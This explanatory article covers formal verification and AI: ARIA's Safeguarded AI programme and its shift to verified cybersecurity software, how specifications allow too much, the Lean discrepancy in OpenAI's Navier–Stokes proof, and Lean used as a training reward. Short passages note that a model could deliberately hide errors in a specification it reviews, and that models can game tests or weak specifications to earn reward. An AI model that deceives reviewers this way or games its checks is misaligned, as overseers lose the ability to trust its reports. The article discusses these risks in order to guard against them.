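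### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Shortly before the October deadline, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every application. The chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

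Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He thought better tools for using those abilities would be worth more, so the £18 million went into the tools.

He was right about proof search. Within a year, Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem without any money from ARIA. His argument is weaker for controllers. A language model that writes excellent Lean doesn't make the neural network running a power grid easier to verify, and most published examples of verified neural controllers are still small. The cancellation also ended ARIA's attempt to create an organisation whose board would decide which dangerous capabilities to release. Teams in the programme can use commercial models instead, but ARIA has no say in how the companies release them.

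Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Her new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It covers this in one sentence and refers readers to the interview with Dalrymple, which discusses only the speed of AI progress, so it's hard to judge how ARIA reached this conclusion.

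An update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page helps explain why the applications also changed. The trials on power grids and supply chains were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than letting people chat with a general model. That plan assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper around one AI does not restrain somebody who uses another AI without one. ARIA therefore cancelled the second phase of trials on physical systems and moved the money for applications towards cybersecurity.

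Safeguarded AI has moved from limiting what an AI can do to protecting the things an AI might attack. The new aim is easier to achieve, because a water company can install verified software without waiting for rival countries to agree. It is also much less ambitious. Dalrymple hoped to find a path to safe transformative AI, but a verified firewall does not address most of the risks from such AI.

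We can't learn much from the change about whether gatekeepers can work. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, and ARIA cancelled the main test before anyone had run it.

### One language for many kinds of model

The scaffolding area is now called Tooling, and ARIA had committed all of the area's funding by May 2026. The first of Tooling's four parts is mathematical theory.

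Engineers describe a power grid with differential equations, epidemiologists often use random processes, and programmers think in separate steps. These subjects overlap. A lockdown, for example, changes when people use electricity. Someone who wants to prove that hospitals will keep their power during an epidemic has to combine the models by hand, and the separate tools won't catch a mistake in the translation.

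The theory teams are trying to define a common framework in which people can express each of these modelling languages and combine the models. Ammann is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Circuits, computer programs and many scientific models can be drawn as diagrams of objects connected under certain rules, so a theory of such diagrams might cover them all. If this works, the claim about hospitals would become a single statement that a machine could check, even if one component is a neural network.

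The substrate also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. In the first model of the robot on the roof, the engineers knew the exact odds of a step towards the ledge, but in the later model they knew only an upper limit on them. Many existing tools handle one or the other, but a realistic model of a grid would need both.

Safety requirements can be harder to express than the models. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. To check this, a verifier has to compare the same events with and without the AI's actions. Otherwise, every injury in a storm would count against an AI that controls the grid. But a grid that nobody controls may black out, so a reckless controller would pass this test if it only hurt people whom the blackout would have hurt anyway.

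Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the project to the relational model, Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of data, which led to the database language SQL. A language broad enough to describe everything may be poorly suited to proving specific results. Specialised tools are often fast because they exploit the structure of one kind of model. The theory teams will have to show that a proof in the common language takes less work than translating the models by hand.

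### A database that asks for proofs

The second part is infrastructure. Proof assistants store their work in text files that suit human authors, but Ammann wants a system designed for many AI agents working at once.

Suppose one agent changes a function to return zero for an empty list, while another writes code that divides by the function's result. The two edits are in different files, so ordinary version control will merge them without warning. The problem appears only when someone re-runs the proofs or the program crashes.

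Ammann's design would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that the system can track which depend on which. It could then require a proof before accepting a change, which she calls a "proof-aware write". In the example, the second agent would have to prove that the divisor is never zero. Once the first agent's change was in place, that proof would fail, and the system would reject the merge and identify the condition it broke.

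A kernel can already find this mistake by rechecking the whole project. The new system would check each change as an agent makes it, without rechecking everything else. In seL4, one small feature broke many of the invariants. The database wouldn't have repaired the proofs, but it would have shown immediately which ones needed fixing.

Each agent would also keep its own copy of the data, and many checks would run in parallel. Part of this speed is already available, since the fastest outside checkers for Lean are many times faster than its official kernel. The stronger reason to build ARIA's version is that it would store world models and certificates as well as ordinary proofs. If a verifier found a state in which a learned danger score broke its conditions, the system would keep that state, and the next search for a certificate could start from it.

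According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency originally set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to work on infrastructure and human–AI interaction, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue. Ammann doesn't say how the extra £18 million is divided.

### What people would still have to check

The third part of the toolkit is meant to help people find mistakes in specifications and assumptions. These mistakes matter more as machines take over the proofs, and an engineer who understands power grids but can't read formal code now has little chance of spotting them.

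An auditing tool could help by finding examples of what a specification allows. Given a weak specification for sorting, it could show that a program is allowed to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, and anyone who knows what sorting means would see that something is missing. For an electricity grid, it might show a sequence of events that satisfies every written rule and still leaves a hospital without power.

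Other tools would compare incoming measurements with the world model while a system runs. If demand for electricity rose beyond the range the model allows, the operators would learn that the safety proof no longer applied. This would give a partial check on δ, the gap between the model and reality, which no proof checker can measure.

However, these tools make engineers depend on AI in a new way. If an AI chooses the examples, engineers rely on it to pick the ones that reveal a problem. A kernel rejects bad proofs from an untrustworthy AI, but no similar check exists for a misleading selection of examples. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help people with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists this among the programme's open questions.

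The fourth part is about trust between organisations. A regulator can run a proof checker on a power company's safety proof, but it also needs to know that the proof describes the software the company actually uses. The company may not want to reveal its network's layout. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ARIA wants researchers to adapt these and related methods to large safety proofs, so that a regulator could check a claim about a system it isn't allowed to inspect.

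The same part of the programme covers how to set limits on risk. A checker can confirm that a system stays within an agreed limit, but people have to decide whether a risk of, say, one in 10,000 is acceptable and how much weight to give those who disagree. ARIA is looking for fair ways to make these decisions, including when the people affected can't state their preferences exactly.

### Money for secure software

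Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that once travelled along dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections. ARIA's incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led HACMS, which provided a precedent.

ARIA published the cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May 2026 with a budget of £20 million. It invited proposals from "blue teams" to build important software and prove it secure, and from one independent red team to attack the results. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each and the red team at £2–3 million. The first applications were due on 1 July, and the projects were to start on 1 September and finish by the end of November 2027.

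The teams work in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying something, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team uses the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have only two to four people, but to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average sprint. Over seven sprints, that would come to £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million award, a budget that only makes sense if AI does most of the proving.

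One suggested target is a control system for WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted connections between computers. The control system decides which devices may find and connect to which others. The blue team would have to prove that only authorised devices can do so, even after a user loses access or changes keys. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. Another suggested target is SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. There the attacker may send any bytes at all, and lean-zip's main theorem did not cover that kind of hostile input.

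ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It gets this figure by taking the estimated global cost of cyberattacks and counting only the 30–40% that don't rely on phishing, other tricks on people or compromised suppliers. A few verified components won't prevent all those attacks, so the figure is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what £20 million is likely to achieve. ARIA will judge the teams partly on whether anyone is likely to use their software. If a team hasn't taken steps towards adoption within a year of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

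The red team is the best feature of the call, though its schedule is tight. The attackers in HACMS had six weeks with each vehicle, while ARIA's will have one week per sprint to attack the work of several blue teams. ARIA's attackers can prepare by watching the blue teams' work during the previous six weeks, and they have AI to help. Claude found two bugs in and around lean-zip in about 19 hours of testing, but a week may be too short for systems with subtler faults.

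ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more blue teams. The first round ran from 4 September to 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. On 12 November, ARIA was still promising on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the winners of the first call "in the coming months".

### What can anyone judge so far?

None of the three objections that Dalrymple set out to disprove has had a proper test. Testing the second and third required a certified controller and an organisation willing to use it, and ARIA cancelled the funding that was meant to produce them. Testing the first, that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, still depends on work the tooling teams are doing.

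The first phase of the applications area has produced some preparatory work. ARIA highlights one project, SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and studies supply chains for medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. The interviews can't establish whether a gatekeeper would make a supply chain safer or more efficient, though they may well have shown where such systems would be useful. ARIA let the other first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few of them.

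According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the main product the theory teams must deliver is a dissertation-length definition of the common languages. Under the old timetable, it was due to go to the software teams in September 2026. Ammann keeps the aim but gives no new date. By September 2026, ARIA had marked several theory projects as closed, including one at Edinburgh on the programme's core representation, while others were still active.

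Some of the theory has come out in separate papers. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a project that ARIA funds, published one in April 2026 on Lyapunov functions, a type of certificate often used to show that a system stays stable. They study how to combine certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Large systems will need something like this, because a verifier that divides the possible states into cells can handle only a few variables. But the value of the common language depends on whether people can use it to verify real systems, and nobody can judge that from separate papers.

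The cybersecurity projects should give clearer and earlier evidence. If the first teams started on time, the red team made its first attacks in mid-October. ARIA requires every blue team to publish its specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to check the claims.

The tools may arrive too late for the programme to make much use of them. Under the old timetable, the software teams would have finished in August or September 2027, only a few months before the programme ends, and then handed the code to the new machine-learning non-profit to maintain. ARIA cancelled the award that would have funded that non-profit, and Ammann lists who will maintain the tools as one of the programme's open questions.

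## What if the specification is wrong?

A proof checker can only check a program against its specification. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, users no longer have to search the program for violations of the specification. But the program may still do anything harmful that the specification allows, so users have to check the specification for mistakes instead.

Checking the specification instead of the program is worthwhile when the specification is much easier to read. The zlib theorem is four lines long, and mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one. But seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code, so someone who doesn't trust the code still has 4,900 lines to read. AI makes gaps in a specification more dangerous. A human programmer given a vague request usually tries to do something sensible, whereas an automated search can stop at the first program and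 proof that pass.

### Specifications that allow too much

The simplest mistake is to leave out a requirement. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the output to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the output.

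One of Lahiri's own examples also has a gap. Removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. He specifies the second meaning with two conditions: every number in the output must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the output. The list 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies both, so a program could meet the specification and still add a duplicate.

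People also forget to specify things that seem obvious, such as that the program should finish. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, includes an example from Niels Voss. A student has to write a program that takes any number and returns a larger prime. The student proves that a suitable function exists, without showing how to compute it, and hands in a program that loops forever. Lean accepts the program as having the required type and properties.

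### Theorems about nothing

Many theorems have the form "if P, then Q". If P is never true, the theorem holds whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuous.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove in Lean that a bank's software blocks payments from any account with a balance below zero, and represents balances as natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtracting 50 from 30 gives 0. No balance can ever be below zero, so the theorem is true even if the software blocks nothing.

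Lean's functions must return something for every input, so mathlib often supplies a default value where a mathematician would say there is no answer. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* how this can hide a mistake. In one of their examples, n is the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, since every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes n to be 0 and accepts proofs about it.

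Engineers can catch many of these errors by looking for one example that satisfies all the conditions. For the bank, they would look for a balance below zero, and Lean could quickly prove that there isn't one.

A condition can also be possible but unproven. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a way to attack an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean has checked every implication in the paper, but the code doesn't define the equations. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations come in only through the assumptions. The paper makes this clear, but someone who heard only that Lean had accepted it could easily think it proved more.

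### When plus means times

Some formal statements don't mean what they appear to mean. Jason Rute gave a two-line example:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean use multiplication wherever the file has a plus sign between natural numbers. The theorem is therefore that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. Printing the axioms reveals nothing unusual, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Anyone would notice the trick in a file this short, but the Riemann proof has about 17 million lines.

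Rute proposed that someone other than the prover write the theorem in a separate file. A tool would check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, after Lean has replaced the notation with the underlying definitions. In the separate file, plus would still mean addition, so the tool would reject the proof. Two people had built prototypes by May 2025.

A separate statement only helps if it is correct. Rute wanted people to write it independently of the proof, test it extensively and, ideally, read it with the notation expanded. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis was the separate statement for the Riemann proof.

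### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions. The problem asks whether the equations can "blow up", that is, predict an infinitely fast flow at some point, and OpenAI answered that they can. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a Lean version.

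Most mathematicians who work on the Navier-Stokes problem want to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force acting on it, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* But the official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, has four versions, and two of them allow such a force. OpenAI's proof needs a force unlike anything in nature, and three mathematicians soon posted a proof that its method can't work without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that "the most important problem is unsolved".

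Howlett is a little unfair to say that the AI exploited a loophole, since OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to all four versions, and two mathematicians had already spent years on blow-up with a force. But the specification was incomplete. A leading expert wrote it, and it was public for 26 years with a million-dollar prize, yet it still allowed an answer that many experts don't much care about.

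In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found a separate problem: the code proves some of the intermediate steps differently. They don't dispute the final theorem and take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

One step limits the size of a function's derivatives, given the derivatives of the input function used to calculate it. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about the input, so it doesn't prove the paper's claim. The difference comes from an infinite sum in each proof. In the paper, the terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink with the fourth power, which requires an extra derivative.

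Another step limits the effect of pressure in part of the fluid. The paper's limit depends on the size of the difference in velocity between two solutions. The Lean version's limit also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

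Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI told reporters that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, because different models found the proof and wrote the Lean version. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents running an internal model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

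Bastounis and colleagues explain why an AI translating a proof into Lean might depart from the original text. The AI revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If a step in the text is wrong, the AI has to replace it to succeed. They tested this with a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

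So Lean's check covers OpenAI's theorem but not its paper. That's enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up, but not for mathematicians who hope to learn from the proof. They already have trouble reading the 166-page paper. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Similarly, an AI might supply a verified program with a clear explanation of how it works, but the explanation might describe a different program.

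### Translating whole books

OpenAI's agents had a published problem to prove, but an AI translating a whole textbook into Lean also has to write the definitions and theorem statements, and any of them could misstate what the book says. For example, Lean will accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes even if the book's theorem was about odd numbers.

In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean and had used other AIs to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the AI had proved exactly the results that mathlib already contained. These are complaints about individual books, not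 an audit of all 26, but they suggest that the AI reviewers approved translations with errors that experts quickly spotted.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They generalise the example of the smallest number that isn't a sum by replacing the sum with a polynomial equation and asking for the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. No algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether that n exists, so an AI can't always tell whether a sentence about n refers to anything.

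The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't rule out a translator that works well on real textbooks. Human translators face the same limit, and textbooks rarely depend on whether such a number exists. An AI could also leave the question open by adding "if n exists" to the theorem.

### Writing down what the user wants

A textbook gives the AI a complete text to translate, but someone who asks for a program usually supplies a sentence or two and hasn't thought about most of the details. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls turning such a request into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and treats it as a different problem from autoformalisation because the request is incomplete. The main difficulty is that only the user can judge whether the specification is right.

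Lahiri doesn't think every program needs a complete specification. He describes a range of options, from a few examples to a full description:

| Form | Example | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The shared elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2, 3 | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | Every element of the output is in both lists | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
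| Logical contract | The same condition for all possible lists, in a language such as Dafny | Proves it before the program runs |
| Domain-specific language | A full description of the format of an internet message | Generates a correct program from the description |

The last option removes the separate program. 3DGen uses AI agents to turn the written standards for internet messages into formal descriptions, and a verified tool then generates the code that reads the messages from those descriptions. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. People still have to check each description, but they can do so by comparing it with the written standard.

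For ordinary requests, Lahiri's group built TiCoder, which has the user answer questions. It generates several programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. A user who wants the shared elements of two lists might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the repeated 2.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. They were still wrong about one time in six, and the study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also asks only about differences between its candidate programs, so if all the candidates are based on the same misunderstanding of the request, its questions won't reveal the mistake.

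### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification before anyone writes the program. They take inputs whose correct outputs they know and check that the specification accepts those outputs. Then they alter the outputs to make them wrong and count how many the specification rejects. Lahiri calls accepting correct outputs soundness and rejecting wrong ones completeness.

Suppose a program has to sort 3, 1, 2. All three specifications below accept the right answer, 1, 2, 3, but they differ on wrong answers:

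| Specification | Empty list | 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 1 of 4 |
| In order and the right length | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 3 of 4 |
| In order, with each number as often as in the input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 4 of 4 |

The score depends on which wrong answers the engineers try. If they had tried only 3, 2, 1, all three specifications would have scored 100%. Lahiri says the wrong answers should resemble mistakes that people and AIs make, and that this is hard to achieve.

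This kind of testing exposed the gap in the specification that experts had labelled "strong". In the same evaluation, it found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. Lahiri also reports a study of real bugs in large Java projects, where conditions written by language models caught only one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. Most of the research he surveys comes from his own group. Much of it used models that are now old, so today's models may do better.

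Engineers can run a similar test by deliberately altering a verified program, such as by changing "less than" to "at most", and trying to prove it correct again. If the proof still succeeds, either the change was harmless or the specification doesn't cover it, and a person has to decide which.

Back-translation is easier for people who can't read formal code. An AI that hasn't seen the original request translates the specification into plain language, and the user compares the translation with the request. This would catch a theorem about prime numbers that should have been about odd ones. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the back-translation may be unfaithful. In their example with the missing n, an AI would probably translate mathlib's function as "the smallest number such that". This matches the original text but leaves out the default value of 0.

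A stronger check is to have two people or AIs formalise the same request separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. The kernel can check that proof, so nobody has to trust an AI's opinion that they match. If they aren't equivalent, an input on which they differ, such as the empty list, shows the user what to decide. But this check won't reveal a gap that both versions share, such as a missing requirement that the program finish.

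### How much must people still read?

Someone has to read the final statement, every definition it depends on and every assumption. That can mean reading thousands of lines, as with the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. For software, good design can reduce the reading. Lahiri says one well-chosen condition on a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for its individual functions.

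AI can help with the rest, as it did for Bastounis and colleagues. When they asked ChatGPT about the step with the extra derivative, it identified the mismatch in less than three and a half minutes and gave page and line numbers. They had told it which step to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem alone. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. Anyone who could read both versions could then use ChatGPT's line numbers to confirm the mismatch without trusting ChatGPT.

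An AI's report that it found no problems with a specification gives people nothing to check. A counterexample is a certificate they can check, like the factors of 8051, but there is no certificate for the claim that a specification captures what somebody wants. If people approve a specification because an AI raised no objection, they are trusting the AI again, and Meta's experience suggests that they shouldn't yet.

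People can test how far to trust an AI's review of a specification by planting, say, 20 known errors and counting how many it finds. If it finds 18, it will probably catch most honest mistakes of the same kind. The test wouldn't work against a model that deliberately hides errors, because it could report the planted ones and leave out its own. Hiding an error would be less likely to succeed if a different company's model also reviewed the specification. People would then be relying on at least one of the models being both competent and honest. A proof checker's kernel can't verify that, but it is easier to believe than the same claim about the AI that wrote the program alone.

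## How does a proof checker become a training reward?

Developers also use proof assistants to grade AI models during training. Lean can check millions of attempts without a person reading any of them, and it almost never passes a wrong proof. The best-documented systems trained this way are Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By late 2026 general-purpose models were better than both at writing Lean, but outsiders know much less about how companies trained those models.

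### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. To do this with Lean, a developer gives the model a formal statement without a proof, and the model writes several attempts at one. Lean checks each attempt, which earns a reward of 1 if it is a complete proof of that statement and 0 otherwise. The software then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and moves on to new statements.

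DeepSeek decides how much each attempt should count with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same theorem:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that proof again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The numbers change with the success rate:

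| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the theorem.

This makes the choice of problems important. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, and the model has a one-in-four chance of proving each. It will prove the whole theorem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of 32 attempts has only a 3% chance of containing a success. If the developer poses each lemma as a separate problem, the group of 32 attempts at each lemma will almost certainly contain several successes.

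### Splitting theorems into lemmas

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to plan a proof and outline it in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each step. A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to fill the gaps. When it filled all of them, the result was a complete proof of a theorem that the smaller model couldn't prove in one go.

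The team collected hundreds of these proofs, combined each with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in ordinary language, and used them to train a model with 671 billion parameters to plan a proof before writing it. They also turned each step into two new training problems, one of which let the model assume the earlier steps.

Reinforcement learning came next. In each round, the model attempted each of 256 theorems 32 times, which gave Lean 8,192 proofs to check. The team used only theorems that were hard for the model but it could already sometimes prove. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan, which improved its accuracy on complicated theorems.

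They tested the result on miniF2F, which consists of formalised problems taken largely from school competitions. The model solved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. The last figure would mean little without a proof checker, because someone would have to find a valid proof among thousands of invalid ones. On PutnamBench, which draws on a hard American competition for undergraduates, the model solved only 49 of 658 problems.

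Better training problems can make up for a smaller model. *Goedel-Prover-V2* describes a model that was trained on artificial problems of steadily increasing difficulty and learned to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of the miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each, slightly more than DeepSeek's model, which is about 80 times larger.

### Eighty million statements

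AlphaProof's developers worked on a much larger scale. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), they trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia, summarising the full account published in *Nature* in November 2025, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million. That is about 80 for each original problem and about 300 times the number of theorems in mathlib.

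Many of these translations were wrong, but Thomas Hubert, who helped to lead the project, said in *DeepMind’s latest* that "there are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations". AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. If a problem about odd numbers is mistranslated into one about even numbers, it is still a precise claim, and Lean can still check whether AlphaProof has proved or disproved it. A mistranslation that would invalidate a safety guarantee can therefore still be useful for training.

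DeepSeek's model writes a whole proof at once, while AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps in Lean. It uses a version of AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that AlphaProof has a value network, which estimates how promising an unfinished proof is. Every proof that Lean accepts goes back into training, which helps the system with harder problems.

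When a problem is still too hard after weeks of this general training, AlphaProof generates variations of it, such as special cases, and trains on those. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as a second reinforcement learning loop that starts from the general model but uses only the target problem and its variants. The system gets rewards for solving the easier variants while it still can't solve the target, and it keeps training until it finds a full solution.

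Google DeepMind tried this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved another. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The result was remarkable, but the systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of 4.5 hours. People also had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. In the contest, unlike in training, a proof of a mistranslated problem would have scored nothing.

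### The strongest systems of 2026

Developers kept training specialised provers. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, learned to build a proof lemma by lemma, checking each with Lean. It solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). In July 2026 the French company Mistral released Leanstral 1.5, a free model that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that the model solved 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems after three stages of training, ending with reinforcement learning.

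General-purpose models have since done better. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected several of them to Lean through a simple program. The model edits a file, gets Lean's errors after every edit, and can search mathlib. When it submits a proof, a separate tool checks that the proof establishes the original statement. If the check fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. The program gives no instructions for planning or dividing up the proof.

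| System | Effort allowed | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Up to 1,024 attempts | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Up to 184 attempts | 86 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Up to 4 million tokens an attempt | 587 of 672 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | One long attempt, averaging $1.08 | 598 of 672 |
| GPT-5.5 in h1 | One long attempt | 670 of 672 |

These systems had different amounts of computing power, so the table isn't a fair comparison of training methods. The gap is clearer on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral exam. Leanstral 1.5 solved 34, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO, at an average cost of about $8 each.

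Training with Lean may still matter. Moalla and colleagues describe most leading models as black boxes, and the companies may have used Lean rewards to train them. They also can't rule out that some models saw the benchmark problems in training, although they used models older than the problems where they could. Still, their results suggest that a company no longer needs a separate model just for proofs.

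Specialised systems still occasionally perform better. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with a general model, has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though these solutions have not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Nexus proved Erdős problem 125, on which all 16 of h1's attempts failed.

### Rewards for verified programs

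Reinforcement learning works the same way for software. The developer supplies a specification, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and the checker accepts or rejects the pair. Developers more often reward coding models for passing tests, but a model can pass those by handling only the inputs they cover. Rewarding proofs prevents this, though the model can still exploit a weak specification.

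Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 in two settings. i-SCOOP reports that in one, the model receives a theorem, tries to prove or disprove it, and uses Lean's feedback to revise its answer until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it works as a coding agent. The Decoder says that Mistral trained the model mainly for mathematics, but that it also found five previously unknown bugs in 57 open-source projects, including an overflow error in the Rust library varinteger. Finding bugs this way is useful, but much easier than writing a large program and proving it correct.

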